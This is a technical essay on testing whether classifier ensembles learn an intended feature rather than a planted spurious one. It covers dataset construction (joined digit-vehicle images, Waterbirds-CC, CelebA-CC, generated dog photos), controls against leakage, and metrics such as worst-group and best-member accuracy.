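# Testing whether an ensemble finds the intended feature, using planted spurious features

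## What the test asks

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. The designer usually wants it to use one property of the input, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. Other properties often predict the labels just as well, and training can produce a classifier that relies on one of those instead. Such a property, called a shortcut or a spurious feature, stops predicting the labels when conditions change. One proposed safeguard is to train several classifiers on the same examples, in the hope that at least one will use the intended property. A planted-feature test checks whether that happens. The experimenter adds a spurious feature to the training data, trains the classifiers, and then examines each one on data where the planted and intended features indicate different labels.

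### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with photographs of cows and camels. Every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both label every training photograph correctly. They would disagree on a cow in the desert, which the first would label a cow and the second a camel, but the training set contains no such photograph.

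Here the animal is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one. A conflict case is a photograph in which the two point to different labels, such as the cow in the desert. When the training data contains no conflict cases, the two features are perfectly correlated, and the labels support both rules equally.

When the correlation is complete, the training data contains no exceptions to it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used the same animals earlier, but with only most of the cows in green pastures. If one cow in fifty stands on a beach, the background classifier gets that photograph wrong in training and the animal classifier gets it right, so an engineer can look for the exceptions and give them extra weight. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research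 on spurious correlations depends on exceptions of this kind.

Milder versions occur in hospitals. In a chest X-ray collection that Lee and colleagues cite, many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a thin chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does badly on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

### Why held-out data does not settle it

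The usual check on a classifier is to hold back some of the labelled data and measure accuracy on it. That check is no use here, and a definition from Lee and colleagues makes it plain why. Let p be the distribution that produces the training data, F the set of functions that the training method has to choose from, and L(f) the risk of a function f, meaning its expected loss on p. The ε-optimal set is

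F(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

or in words, every function whose risk is at most ε. For small ε these are the data-consistent functions, the ones with zero or near-zero error on the training distribution. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to the set, even at ε = 0.

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, risk is the error rate. Two functions in the set can give different answers only where at least one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most 2ε of the distribution. With ε at 1%, they should differ on no more than 20 of 1,000 held-out photographs on average. Those differences are ordinary errors (on a blurred cow, say) and carry no information about cows in deserts. At ε = 0, the expected number is zero. Collecting more photographs from the same farms and deserts doesn't help. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues,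 2021) notes that even with unlimited training data, a classifier could be perfect on the training distribution and still recognise birds by the blue sky behind them.

The set of functions that fit the training data is also larger than the story suggests. If each photograph is reduced to two facts, the animal and the ground, the training labels fix the answer for a cow on grass and a camel on sand but leave the other two combinations open. Four functions then fit the data: go by the animal, go by the ground, answer "cow" only when both point to cow, or answer "cow" when either does. Real photographs have far more than two properties, and for a large network the set is practically endless. Lee and colleagues make it manageable by taking a batch of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, and treating two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every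 input in that batch. With n inputs and two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ distinct functions.

All of this requires the intended function to be in the set. With real data we can only assume that it is, but in a planted-feature test the experimenter ensures it by making the intended feature determine the training labels.

### What training tends to find

Chance partly determines which function a training run returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out data. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The networks had similar accuracy on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which are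 inputs designed to probe particular behaviours.

The other part is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the feature that is easiest to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough when a line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, but several are needed when the two alternate in bands. When the data contained both simple and complex features, each perfectly predictive, their networks used the simpler one and ignored the rest. Earlier writers had credited this bias with making neural networks generalise well, and it may do so when the simple feature is the intended one. But when the simple feature is spurious, like the grass, the bias leads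 the network to learn the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues expect this to happen more often as tasks get harder, because a complicated task allows more shortcuts that are simpler than the task itself.

The two findings suggest different outcomes. If random seeds alone can lead networks to learn different shortcuts, training ten networks and keeping them all might be enough to catch the intended feature, but if simplicity bias dominates, all ten will classify by the background. The outcome presumably depends on how much the features differ in difficulty. I see no way to determine that from the training data, on which all ten networks perform equally well, so it has to be tested by experiment.

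### Ensembles and coverage

An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, that all learn the same task. The members can be separate networks, as in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), or several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network, as in Lee and colleagues' method. Heads need less computation, but the shared network may discard a feature before any head can use it. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to designs that rely on a fixed, pre-trained network.

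Engineers normally build ensembles to average them, because unrelated errors cancel out and the average is steadier than any single network. Teney and colleagues explicitly want a group of models to discover predictive patterns that ordinary training misses. This requires coverage, the extent to which the members include the different functions of interest that fit the data. Pagliardini and colleagues picture the members as points spread over the set of functions that fit the data, so that some member lies close to whichever function turns out to be right. Daniels and colleagues set a stricter goal of one member for each human concept that fits the training labels. At minimum, some member must follow the intended feature, and a planted-feature test checks for this first.

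Coverage and average accuracy can rank ensembles in opposite orders. Suppose half of the test photographs are conflict cases, so a pure background classifier scores 50%. One ensemble has nine background classifiers and one perfect animal classifier, for an average of 55%. In another, all ten members use a mix of both features and score 70% each. The second ensemble has the higher average, but only the first has a member that someone could pick out and rely on.

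Lee and colleagues then choose one member of the ensemble. They rank the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the members disagree, obtain the true labels for the top few, and keep the member that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can be enough. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) regard the first stage as the critical one because no selection step can make up for the desired function being missing from the ensemble.

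The same holds for a system that acts only when all members agree and otherwise passes the photograph to a person. If one member computes the intended function, every unanimous answer is correct because it matches that member's answer. If no member does, ten background classifiers will agree that a cow in the desert is a camel, and the person will never see the photograph. A single dissent must be enough to refer the photograph to the person. Pagliardini and colleagues instead average the members' outputs, which signals uncertainty clearly when two members split evenly but much more weakly when ten split nine to one.

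An ensemble could guarantee coverage by having a member for every possible labelling of n photographs, but finding the right member would mean labelling all n by hand, and the rule for asking would send every photograph to a person. The interesting question is therefore whether a few members are enough. Lee and colleagues use two in most of their experiments.

### The four steps

Individual experiments differ in their details, but they share an outline.

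1. Plant: choose an intended feature and a spurious one, and build a labelled training set in which the two agree on every example.
2. Train: fit the ensemble to that set, and confirm that every member predicts well on held-out data of the same kind. Some methods also use unlabelled inputs at this stage.
3. Separate: assemble new inputs on which the two features no longer go together, with labels that follow the intended one.
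4. Score: measure each member separately on the new inputs, and see whether any of them follows the intended feature.

The last step leaves out the problem of selection. The experimenter can use the labels for the separated inputs to find the best member, but a practitioner facing an unknown shortcut can't. A good score therefore shows that at least one member learned the intended feature. A bad score can mean that every member learned the shortcut, or that each learned a blend of the two features.

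Planting also makes it clear what the features are, because the experimenter has assembled the image from two parts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has lacked a general and rigorous definition, which is why earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data.

The test grew out of that work on simplicity bias. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles, found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature, and offered their datasets as a testbed for better methods. Teney and colleagues responded in 2021 by training a diverse set of models and leaving the choice among them for later, and they reported the best model's accuracy alongside the average. In 2022 Lee and colleagues, with DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues,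 with D-BAT, independently had the idea of training ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled data. In 2025 Daniels and colleagues introduced ACE, which encourages members to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs, and scored the members on the spurious feature as well as the intended one.

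## Building training data in which two features always agree

In one standard dataset for this test, each image joins two small pictures. The first comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the second from CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs that includes cars and trucks. In the training set, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a classifier can get every label right by reading the digit or by recognising the vehicle. Lee and colleagues reuse this pairing from Shah and colleagues, with the vehicle as the intended feature and the digit as the spurious one.

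### Four combinations, two of them in training

The experimenter needs two features that each take two values, and inputs for which both values are known. If the features are digit and vehicle, for example, there are four combinations. The training set contains only the two combinations in which the features agree. The test set contains all four, and its labels follow the vehicle. If the method also trains on unlabelled target data, the experimenter draws that data from all four combinations and chooses how often the features conflict. In a balanced design, the shares are as follows, where r is the chosen frequency of conflict.

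| Pair | Training set | Test set | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and car | 1/2 | 1/4 | (1 − r)/2 |
| One and truck | 1/2 | 1/4 | (1 − r)/2 |
| Zero and truck | 0 | 1/4 | r/2 |
| One and car | 0 | 1/4 | r/2 |

The training column would be the same if the digit were the intended feature. The experimenter's choice of intended feature affects only the test labels, so the same trained ensemble can be scored for either feature.

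Daniels and colleagues call r the mix rate and define it as the probability that the features disagree on an input from the target distribution. With more than two features, any input on which at least two of them disagree counts. They also give each conflicting combination a rate of its own, and with two features these add up to the mix rate:

r = P(zero and truck) + P(one and car)

Two datasets with the same mix rate can divide it very differently, which matters for the photographic datasets below. The mix rate also greatly affects how well some training methods do, so researchers should always report it.

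Two terms are easy to confuse with the mix rate. Some papers report a spurious ratio, which is the share of target inputs on which the features agree. With two binary features, it is one minus the mix rate, so a mix rate of 0.1 is a spurious ratio of 0.9. The "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues' DivDis paper describes the labelled training data. At 0, the training features agree completely, and at 1, the training data has the same distribution as the target data. A planted-feature test normally uses a mix ratio of 0, whereas a mix rate of 0 would leave no conflict cases in the unlabelled data.

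### Points on a plane

The smallest version of the test, Lee and colleagues' quadrant task, uses points with two coordinates between −1 and 1 instead of images. Training points with label 0 are spread evenly over the upper-left quadrant, and those with label 1 over the lower-right. A model can fit the training data by checking either whether a point is left or right of centre or whether it is above or below. In the target data, label 0 covers the whole left half of the square and label 1 the whole right half, so left-or-right is the intended feature and the mix rate is 0.5.

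The experimenter knows the distribution exactly and can draw each member's decision boundary. The two features are equally difficult, since swapping the coordinates turns one into the other, so simplicity bias doesn't favour either. A network doesn't have to choose between them, though, because a diagonal line through the centre also separates the training points perfectly. Lee and colleagues describe this diagonal as the simplest function that existing methods learn. It cuts each of the two unseen quadrants in half, so the experimenter can recognise a member that has blended the features by its score, which should be 100% on the familiar quadrants and 50% on the unseen ones, or 75% overall.

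Daniels and colleagues replaced the task's evenly spread points with a tight cluster in the middle of each quadrant, to better resemble real binary features, which have empty space between their values. In the original task, a boundary that tilts slightly from the vertical axis misclassifies some target points, but with clusters it can tilt much further and still classify every point correctly. The diagonal now runs through both unseen clusters.

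Lee and colleagues add noise along the horizontal axis to make the intended feature harder to learn. The left-or-right rule then makes some mistakes even on training data, while the above-or-below rule makes none. This variation is useful, but the correlation is no longer strictly complete, because the labels match the spurious feature slightly more often than the intended one.

### Two pictures in one

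Joined pictures keep most of this control and require a real image classifier. The experimenter builds each input from two separately labelled images, so the labels can be combined in any proportion, including four groups of equal size. Pagliardini and colleagues place an MNIST zero or one above either a CIFAR-10 photograph or an item from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as the digits. In the clothing version, the intended feature is whether the garment is a coat or a dress.

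The digit is deliberately much easier to learn than the vehicle. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the middle pixels are enough to separate the two digits, since a one has ink there and a zero doesn't. Cars and trucks can't be separated so simply. The experimenter can increase or reduce this difference in difficulty by changing the second picture.

In joined pictures, the two features occupy different parts of the image, which is artificial but makes it easier to check which feature a network uses. Lee and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, and find one output head relying on the digit region and the other on the vehicle region. But a network can drop one of these features by ignoring half of the picture, and it has no comparable way to ignore an object's texture while attending to its shape. Success on joined pictures may therefore overstate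 how well a method separates features that overlap.

Coloured digits avoid that problem. In Pagliardini and colleagues' version, all ten digits appear in training, each in its own colour, and the colours are random in the test set. Colour and shape share the same pixels. If all ten colours are equally likely, nine test images in ten are conflict cases, and a classifier that uses only colour scores about 10%, compared with 50% for a classifier that uses only the digit on joined pictures with random digits.

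Pagliardini and colleagues also build unlabelled data from categories that never occur in training, such as digits above frogs and cats. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so the intended feature has no value there and the mix rate is undefined. This tests whether a method works without unlabelled examples of the kinds of pictures used in the test.

### Deleting the exceptions from existing benchmarks

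Several older benchmarks have a strong but incomplete correlation between the two features, and deleting the exceptions makes it complete. Lee and colleagues did this to three of these benchmarks and added "CC", for complete correlation, to their names.

Waterbirds consists of cut-out waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The kind of bird is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 show a bird on its matching background, in groups of 3,498 and 1,057. The other 240 images, about 5% of the set, are in groups of 184 and 56. Deleting them produces Waterbirds-CC. The target data is unchanged, with half of the birds of each kind on each background.

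CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each annotated for 40 attributes. Daniels and colleagues keep only blond women and dark-haired men for training, with hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the spurious one. The CelebA-CC tasks in Lee and colleagues' paper use four different pairs of attributes, including a slightly open mouth paired with lipstick, and wavy hair paired with high cheekbones. Results under the same name are therefore not comparable between the two papers.

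MultiNLI is a language benchmark in which each example has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Contradictions often contain words such as "no", "never" and "nothing", so a model can use negation as a shortcut. Lee and colleagues keep all three labels, so the absence of negation can't separate entailment from neutral. Daniels and colleagues merge those two labels into one and call the result MultiNLI-CC-Binary. Every training example is then either a contradiction with negation or a non-contradiction without it, so negation and the relation between the sentences each fully determine the label.

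The target data for these benchmarks has very uneven groups. Daniels and colleagues report the following shares for the two kinds of conflict case:

| Dataset | Combinations in training | Shares of the two conflict groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 0.4 and 0.1 |
| CelebA-CC | blond women, dark-haired men | 0.49 and 0.01 |
| MultiNLI-CC-Binary | contradiction with negation, non-contradiction without | 0.03 and 0.47 |

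Each pair adds up to 0.5, so all three datasets have the same mix rate. In Waterbirds-CC, the imbalance arises because one kind of bird is about four times as common as the other. In CelebA-CC, one of the two conflict groups, presumably blond men, is so small that an ensemble member could misclassify all of it and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

Such a small group also provides little training signal. Daniels and colleagues train on batches of 64 unlabelled images, and a group that makes up 1% of the data would be missing from about half of those batches. When they lower the mix rate to 0.1, they keep the two conflict groups in the same proportion to each other, so the smaller CelebA group shrinks to 0.2% of the data and would be missing from almost nine in ten batches.

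### Generated photographs

An image generator can supply combinations that are rare in collected photographs. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Their prompts followed a template with slots for breed, background, fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers kept the picture only if the caption contained the important keywords. They made the same number of pictures for every combination of breed and background that they used, which avoids the unequal group sizes of CelebA.

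Spawrious as published lacks the complete correlation this test requires. In its one-to-one version, each breed appears against a characteristic background in 97% of its pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The remaining pictures all share one background, such as a beach. An experimenter can delete these pictures, much as Lee and colleagues did with Waterbirds.

The many-to-many version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In the easy variant, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear only in snow and on the beach. The background therefore identifies the pair of breeds, but it can't separate a bulldog from a dachshund when both parts of the training data are used together. Merging each pair of breeds into one label would make both features fully predictive. Using only the first part of the data would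 do the same, since each breed there has its own background.

The test set also needs pictures in which breed and background agree as they did in training. In the easy one-to-one variant, every test picture shows a breed on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so the test set's mix rate is 1 and a classifier that uses only the background would score zero. Without agreeing pictures, it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from reliance on the background or from a general failure on new pictures. Agreeing pictures are easy to generate from the template.

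Captions are a weak check on the labels. Lynch and colleagues give "dog" as an example keyword, and a filter for that word would pass a labrador generated from a prompt for a corgi. The generator may also have learned correlations that nobody planted, such as thicker coats on dogs in snow, and a network could learn them from the images.

### Checks on the design

An ensemble member may score badly on the intended feature because the network could not have learned that feature even without the spurious one. To rule this out, the experimenter trains a control, using the same network and number of examples, on data in which the label follows the intended feature and the spurious feature is random. The control's accuracy is roughly the highest score a member can be expected to reach. Lee and colleagues' experiments with joined pictures include such a control where the mix ratio is 1, since digit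 and vehicle are unrelated in that training data.

The upper bound on accuracy can be low. For a collage of four images, each shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Lee and colleagues list an upper bound of 99.7% for the MNIST digit but only 68.7% for the CIFAR picture. An ensemble member that scores 65% on the CIFAR picture would have learned most of what was available.

With joined pictures, the control requires only computing time. It is harder to make for Waterbirds-CC. The smallest group in the original training set has 56 images, so a balanced selection from that set could contain at most 224, compared with the 4,555 that the ensemble trains on. A network that did badly on so few images might only have needed more of them. Pasting the same birds onto random backgrounds would be better.

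A second control shows which feature is easier to learn. The label follows the spurious feature, the intended feature is random, and the experimenter compares the accuracy and speed of learning with the first control. It also helps to train one ordinary network on the completely correlated data and see which feature it follows on examples where the two features disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues do this for joined pictures and find accuracy close to chance, as expected from a network that reads the digit. If the ordinary network had followed the intended feature, an ensemble's success would not be evidence that it can overcome simplicity bias.

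Difficulty is easy to misjudge from the pictures alone. Lynch and colleagues rated their combinations easy, medium or hard by how well an ordinary classifier did on them, and offer no theoretical explanation for the order.

### Features that nobody planted

The two planted features may not be the only ones that predict the label. In CelebA, for example, if the training set contains only blond women and dark-haired men, hair length, make-up and beards probably predict the label well too. An ensemble member that uses hair length is using neither hair colour nor, strictly, gender. But because hair length mostly goes with gender in the test set, the experimenter would probably record the member as having learned gender, the spurious feature.

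An accidental feature is more misleading when it still agrees with the intended one in the test set. Suppose one camera took all the car photographs and another took all the truck photographs. A member that recognised the camera would get every test picture right, and the experimenter would conclude that it recognised vehicles.

There are two practical ways to search for other features that predict the label. Where annotations exist, as in CelebA, the experimenter can calculate how well each of the other 38 attributes predicts the label after the deletion. Elsewhere, the experimenter can hide both planted features and train a network on what remains. In Waterbirds-CC, for example, the experimenter would cover the bird with a plain shape of fixed size and replace the background with grey. Accuracy clearly above guessing would show that something else predicts the label.

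Unlabelled data adds another accidental feature, namely whether a picture comes from the labelled or unlabelled set. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of D-BAT. If the two sets look different, one member can copy the other on labelled pictures and give the opposite answer on unlabelled ones. That member then fits the labels and disagrees as required without learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ACE.

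An experimenter can check for unintended differences between the two sets by training a classifier to tell them apart, using only pictures on which the planted features agree. The experimenter has to leave out pictures on which the features conflict, because they occur in only one of the sets and would let the classifier identify it. If the classifier does better than guessing, the sets differ in some way that the experimenter did not intend.

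### Keeping the data apart

The experiment needs separate pictures for training, for the unlabelled data, for choosing settings and for the final score. For their digit-based datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues make sure the unlabelled data shares no images with the other sets. With composite pictures, no part can appear in more than one set. If the same truck appears beside a one in training and beside a zero in the test, a network can do well by remembering that truck.

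A less obvious leak comes from choosing the training method's settings, such as how strongly to reward disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues choose them using labelled validation data in which the spurious feature is random. The labels on examples where the two features conflict reveal which feature is intended, and a practitioner would not have those labels. For Waterbirds, they also appear to have used the same validation images twice, once without labels to train for disagreement and once with labels to choose the settings.

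Lee and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy on the training distribution is enough to choose settings. Their evidence comes from grids of settings on the original Waterbirds and CelebA, where the training data still contains exceptions to the correlation. Daniels and colleagues object that under complete correlation this accuracy can't distinguish good settings from bad ones. The objection seems right for the CC datasets, because in Daniels and colleagues' experiments the held-out training loss of DivDis was roughly uncorrelated with its performance on the target data.

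They choose the settings that minimise the sum of the loss on held-out training data and the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled data. This requires no target labels, but it assumes that the disagreement loss is lowest when the members have learned the right features. Whether that holds depends on the method and the mix rate. Any report of the result should state whether the selection procedure used labelled conflict cases.

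### Choosing a design

Joined pictures suit a first experiment. The groups are equal, the controls are easy to run, and the experimenter knows more about what each image contains than with any of the photographic sets. The main reason for caution is that the two features occupy separate parts of the image. Coloured digits provide a second test without that separation.

Photograph and text datasets combine the features more naturally, to varying degrees. Waterbirds is still artificial, with birds pasted onto backgrounds, so an experimenter can make more images of any combination. CelebA and MultiNLI use unedited examples, so their features are entangled much as they would be in practice, but more examples of their rare groups are hard to find. Generated photographs can add to the rare groups in image datasets, if the experimenter checks the labels and looks for unintended patterns the generator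 introduces.

The order matters mostly when an ensemble fails. With joined pictures and a good control, the likely cause of failure is the training method or its settings. On CelebA-CC, the same failure could also come from the scarcity of blond men or from ensemble members that learned to recognise make-up.

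## Scoring whether any member found the intended feature

After training the ensemble, the experimenter runs every member on the test set and records its answers beside the true value of each planted feature. Researchers summarise these records with several scores, and an ensemble can do well on one and badly on another.

### A worked example

This example uses the joined digits and vehicles. All four pairs are equally common in the test set, and the labels follow the vehicle. The table shows the percentage of right answers that seven hypothetical members would give. The last column shows the accuracy each would have if the labels followed the digit instead.

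| Member's rule | Zero and car | One and truck | Zero and truck | One and car | Average | Worst group | Accuracy on digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Vehicle only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| "Truck" if truck AND one | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| "Truck" if truck OR one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Even blend of the two | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
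| Vehicle only, 25% errors | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Opposite of digit | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The AND member fits the training set perfectly, because trucks and ones always occur together there. In the test it gets three of the four pairs right, an average of 75%, but it calls every truck beside a zero a car. An average of 75% doesn't show that a member found the intended feature, even though it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Three other members in the table have the same average, and only one of them uses the vehicle alone.

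The average also depends on how often the features conflict. If a member is right on a share a of the familiar pairs and a share c of the conflict cases, and the test set has mix rate r, then

average accuracy = (1 − r)a + rc

At a mix rate of 0.1, the digit-only member scores 90% while getting every conflict case wrong. Average accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the test set's mix rate, and accuracy on conflict cases alone is more informative.

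### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining label and spurious feature. The example has four groups, and the AND member's score drops from 75% to 0%.

The difference matters with real data too. On the version of MultiNLI with complete correlation, Lee and colleagues compared their DivDis method with Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. The average accuracies were nearly equal, at 79.9% for DivDis and 80.0% for Just Train Twice, but the worst-group accuracies were 71.5% and 40.5%.

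You can't tell from a low worst-group score why a member failed. The digit-only, AND and opposite members all score 0%, for different reasons, while a member that guessed at random would score 50%. An ordinary network that Lee and colleagues trained on Waterbirds-CC also scored below chance on its worst group, with 7.0% accuracy there and 60.5% on average. Reporting the accuracies for all four groups takes little space and helps distinguish failures that have the same minimum.

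Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often the smallest. With 20 test images in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Benoit and colleagues attribute the large spread in their Waterbirds-CC results to this metric. In one of their two-member DivDis experiments, the best member's worst-group accuracy was 49.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three seeds.

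For an ensemble, the order of the two operations matters. The experimenter should find each member's worst group and then take the best member:

maxᵢ min_g A(i, g)

where A(i, g) is member i's accuracy on group g. Reversing the order, so that each group gets its own best member, can give a perfect score to an ensemble that lacks the intended feature. An ensemble of the AND member and the OR member shows this. One of them is always right about a truck beside a zero and the other about a car beside a one, so the reversed score is 100%, but each member has a group that it gets entirely wrong.

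### Best-member accuracy

Best-member accuracy is the accuracy of whichever member does best on the separated data. It is the most direct measure of coverage, provided the experimenter also checks that member's accuracy on each group. The combined ensemble's accuracy can't replace this measure because it can rise without any member learning the intended feature.

Teney and colleagues call this oracle selection because it uses the test labels. Benoit and colleagues also assume an oracle, to study training separately from selection.

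Scoring an ensemble by its best member is open to dispute. Teney and colleagues discuss a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who argue that choosing a model is as hard as fitting one and that a method should come with a selection strategy. Teney and colleagues reply that the best member's accuracy is what an optimal strategy would achieve, so it covers strategies that nobody has invented yet. They add that single-model methods also benefit from hidden selection, because a method that doesn't improve test accuracy rarely gets published. The reply justifies the score as a measure of what training produced, but a practitioner still needs a way to find the best member.

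The score also needs a reference point. In Teney and colleagues' four-picture collages, where every picture predicts the training label, the best of 96 members reached 61.7% on the CIFAR picture. That sounds barely better than guessing, but with an upper bound of 68.7%, the member had covered 63% of the possible distance from chance:

(61.7 − 50) / (68.7 − 50) ≈ 0.63

### Accuracy on both features

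A training method can produce high best-member accuracy because it happens to favour the intended feature, even if it is poor at separating features in general. Scoring the members on the spurious feature as well helps to detect this. For the collages, Teney and colleagues made four test sets, each with one picture that determined the label and three that were random, and recorded the best member's accuracy on each set. A member was typically accurate on only one of the four.

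Daniels and colleagues instead require a different member for each feature. Training doesn't specify which member should go with which feature, so they use test labels to assign them. With two members there are two possible assignments, and the natural choice is the one with the higher total accuracy.

Reporting the two accuracies separately can show a difference between methods that the best member's score does not. On the original Waterbirds, where the training data still contains some exceptions, Daniels and colleagues found that the two DivDis members scored 91.0% on the bird and 72.9% on the background. With ACE, set to assume that at least half of the target images were conflict cases, the scores were 92.8% and 90.7%. Both methods classified the bird about equally well, but only ACE also had a member that classified the background accurately.

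Averaging the two accuracies loses much of this information. Suppose that the test set is balanced and both members get every familiar pair right. If their accuracies on conflict cases are c₁ and c₂, the average after the better assignment is

75% + |c₁ − c₂| / 4

Two digit-only members therefore score 75%, and so do two vehicle-only members, even though only one of these pairs has learned the intended feature. A reader needs both accuracies to tell these cases apart.

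This score covers only the features the experimenter has listed. A member that learned some unrelated feature would do poorly on both lists of labels, and the scores wouldn't indicate what it had learned.

### Members that merely contradict each other

The rate at which members disagree is a poor substitute for the feature labels, because a pair can disagree more often while using fewer features. The last row of the table shows that the digit-only member and its opposite disagree on every test image, although they use only one feature between them. The digit-only and vehicle-only members use two features but disagree on only half of the images.

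Lee and colleagues generalize this example. For any binary classifier, they imagine an "adversary" that gives the opposite answer on every target input. The two classifiers never agree, but they use the same features. This is why DivDis trains its members towards statistical independence instead of maximum disagreement.

The opposite member appeared in Benoit and colleagues' analysis of D-BAT, which penalises agreement on the unlabelled data. They used the task with points in a square and assumed that the first member had learned the spurious feature. When the unlabelled points were balanced and the penalty was strong enough, the second member became the exact reverse of the first.

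A member that reverses the digit on every picture gets all the familiar pairs wrong, so measuring accuracy on those pairs reveals the reversal. If a member reverses the digit only on unlabelled pictures, it passes this check on the training data. The experimenter then has to check the familiar pairs in the target data, where the member mislabels every zero with a car.

More members don't solve the problem. Suppose the training data leaves the labels of four target images open, and that the true labels are 1, 1, 0, 0. Seven members could give these answers:

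0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1111

Any two members agree on at most two of the four images, so the ensemble looks very diverse, yet no member gets more than two images right. Benoit and colleagues generalise this to as many as 2n − 1 members for n images, with none more accurate than guessing. High disagreement shows that the members differ, but the experimenter still has to check whether one of them is right.

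### Correlations and image maps

Another approach is to measure what each member's predictions depend on. Lee and colleagues did this for a version of the points task with three coordinates, any of which could predict the training labels. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each coordinate and each member's output, scaled the three values so that they added up to one, and plotted the member as a point in a triangle. A member that uses a single coordinate lies at a corner, and one that uses all three equally lies in the middle.

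Correlation suits features that vary continuously, such as a position on a plane. It also shows the direction of the dependence. For example, the opposite member in the table has a correlation of −1 with the digit. The vehicle-only member has a correlation of 1 with the vehicle and 0 with the digit, and the AND member has about 0.58 with each. The even blend has 0.5 with each, so a small test set might not distinguish it from the AND member by correlation, but comparing their group accuracies easily does.

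The experimenter must calculate these correlations on data where the features are independent, because on the training set the predictions of a member that uses only the digit also correlate perfectly with the vehicle. Scaling hides how strong the correlations are. A member with correlations of 0.3, 0 and 0 lands on the same corner as one with 0.9, 0 and 0, though its predictions follow the feature much less closely. The unscaled values should therefore appear beside the plot.

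Grad-CAM maps serve a similar purpose for images, and they are especially useful because they work on the training images, where all the members give the same answer. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the highlighted region with the one that ought to matter, either by eye or automatically with the object outlines that some datasets include. Teney and colleagues use a simpler map, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, averaged over ten test images.

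A map indicates which part of an image a member uses, but the same part can contain several features. A map cannot separate colour from shape in a coloured digit, and a member that relies on the bird in Waterbirds might be using its plumage, outline or size. A map also would not clearly distinguish the AND member from the OR member, since both use both halves of the picture. Maps are most useful as a check on a member that already has good group accuracies. If the map for such a member highlights only the digit, either the map is misleading or the test set contains an unintended correlation.

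### Finding the member with a few labels

A good best-member score establishes that some member has the feature, but someone still has to identify that member. DivDis relies on labels for the target inputs that divide the members most, which Lee and colleagues call active querying. They measure the disagreement on an input x by adding up the differences between the members' outputs:

D(x) = Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, over all pairs of members

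By default, a person labels the 16 inputs with the largest totals. On the joined digits and vehicles, one label was enough, as expected if one member uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle.

Random querying labels an arbitrary sample instead. It needs more labels because many of the sampled inputs are familiar pairs on which the members agree. With two pure members and a mix rate of 0.5, five random labels have a 97% chance of including at least one conflict case. At a mix rate of 0.1, it takes 29 labels to reach 95%. But people can do the labelling before the ensemble exists and reuse the labels for several ensembles. Lee and colleagues found that 32 random labels were enough on the digits and vehicles.

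They also derive a number of random labels that is always sufficient. Let N be the number of members, Δ the difference in error rate between the best member and the runner-up, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. Then

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

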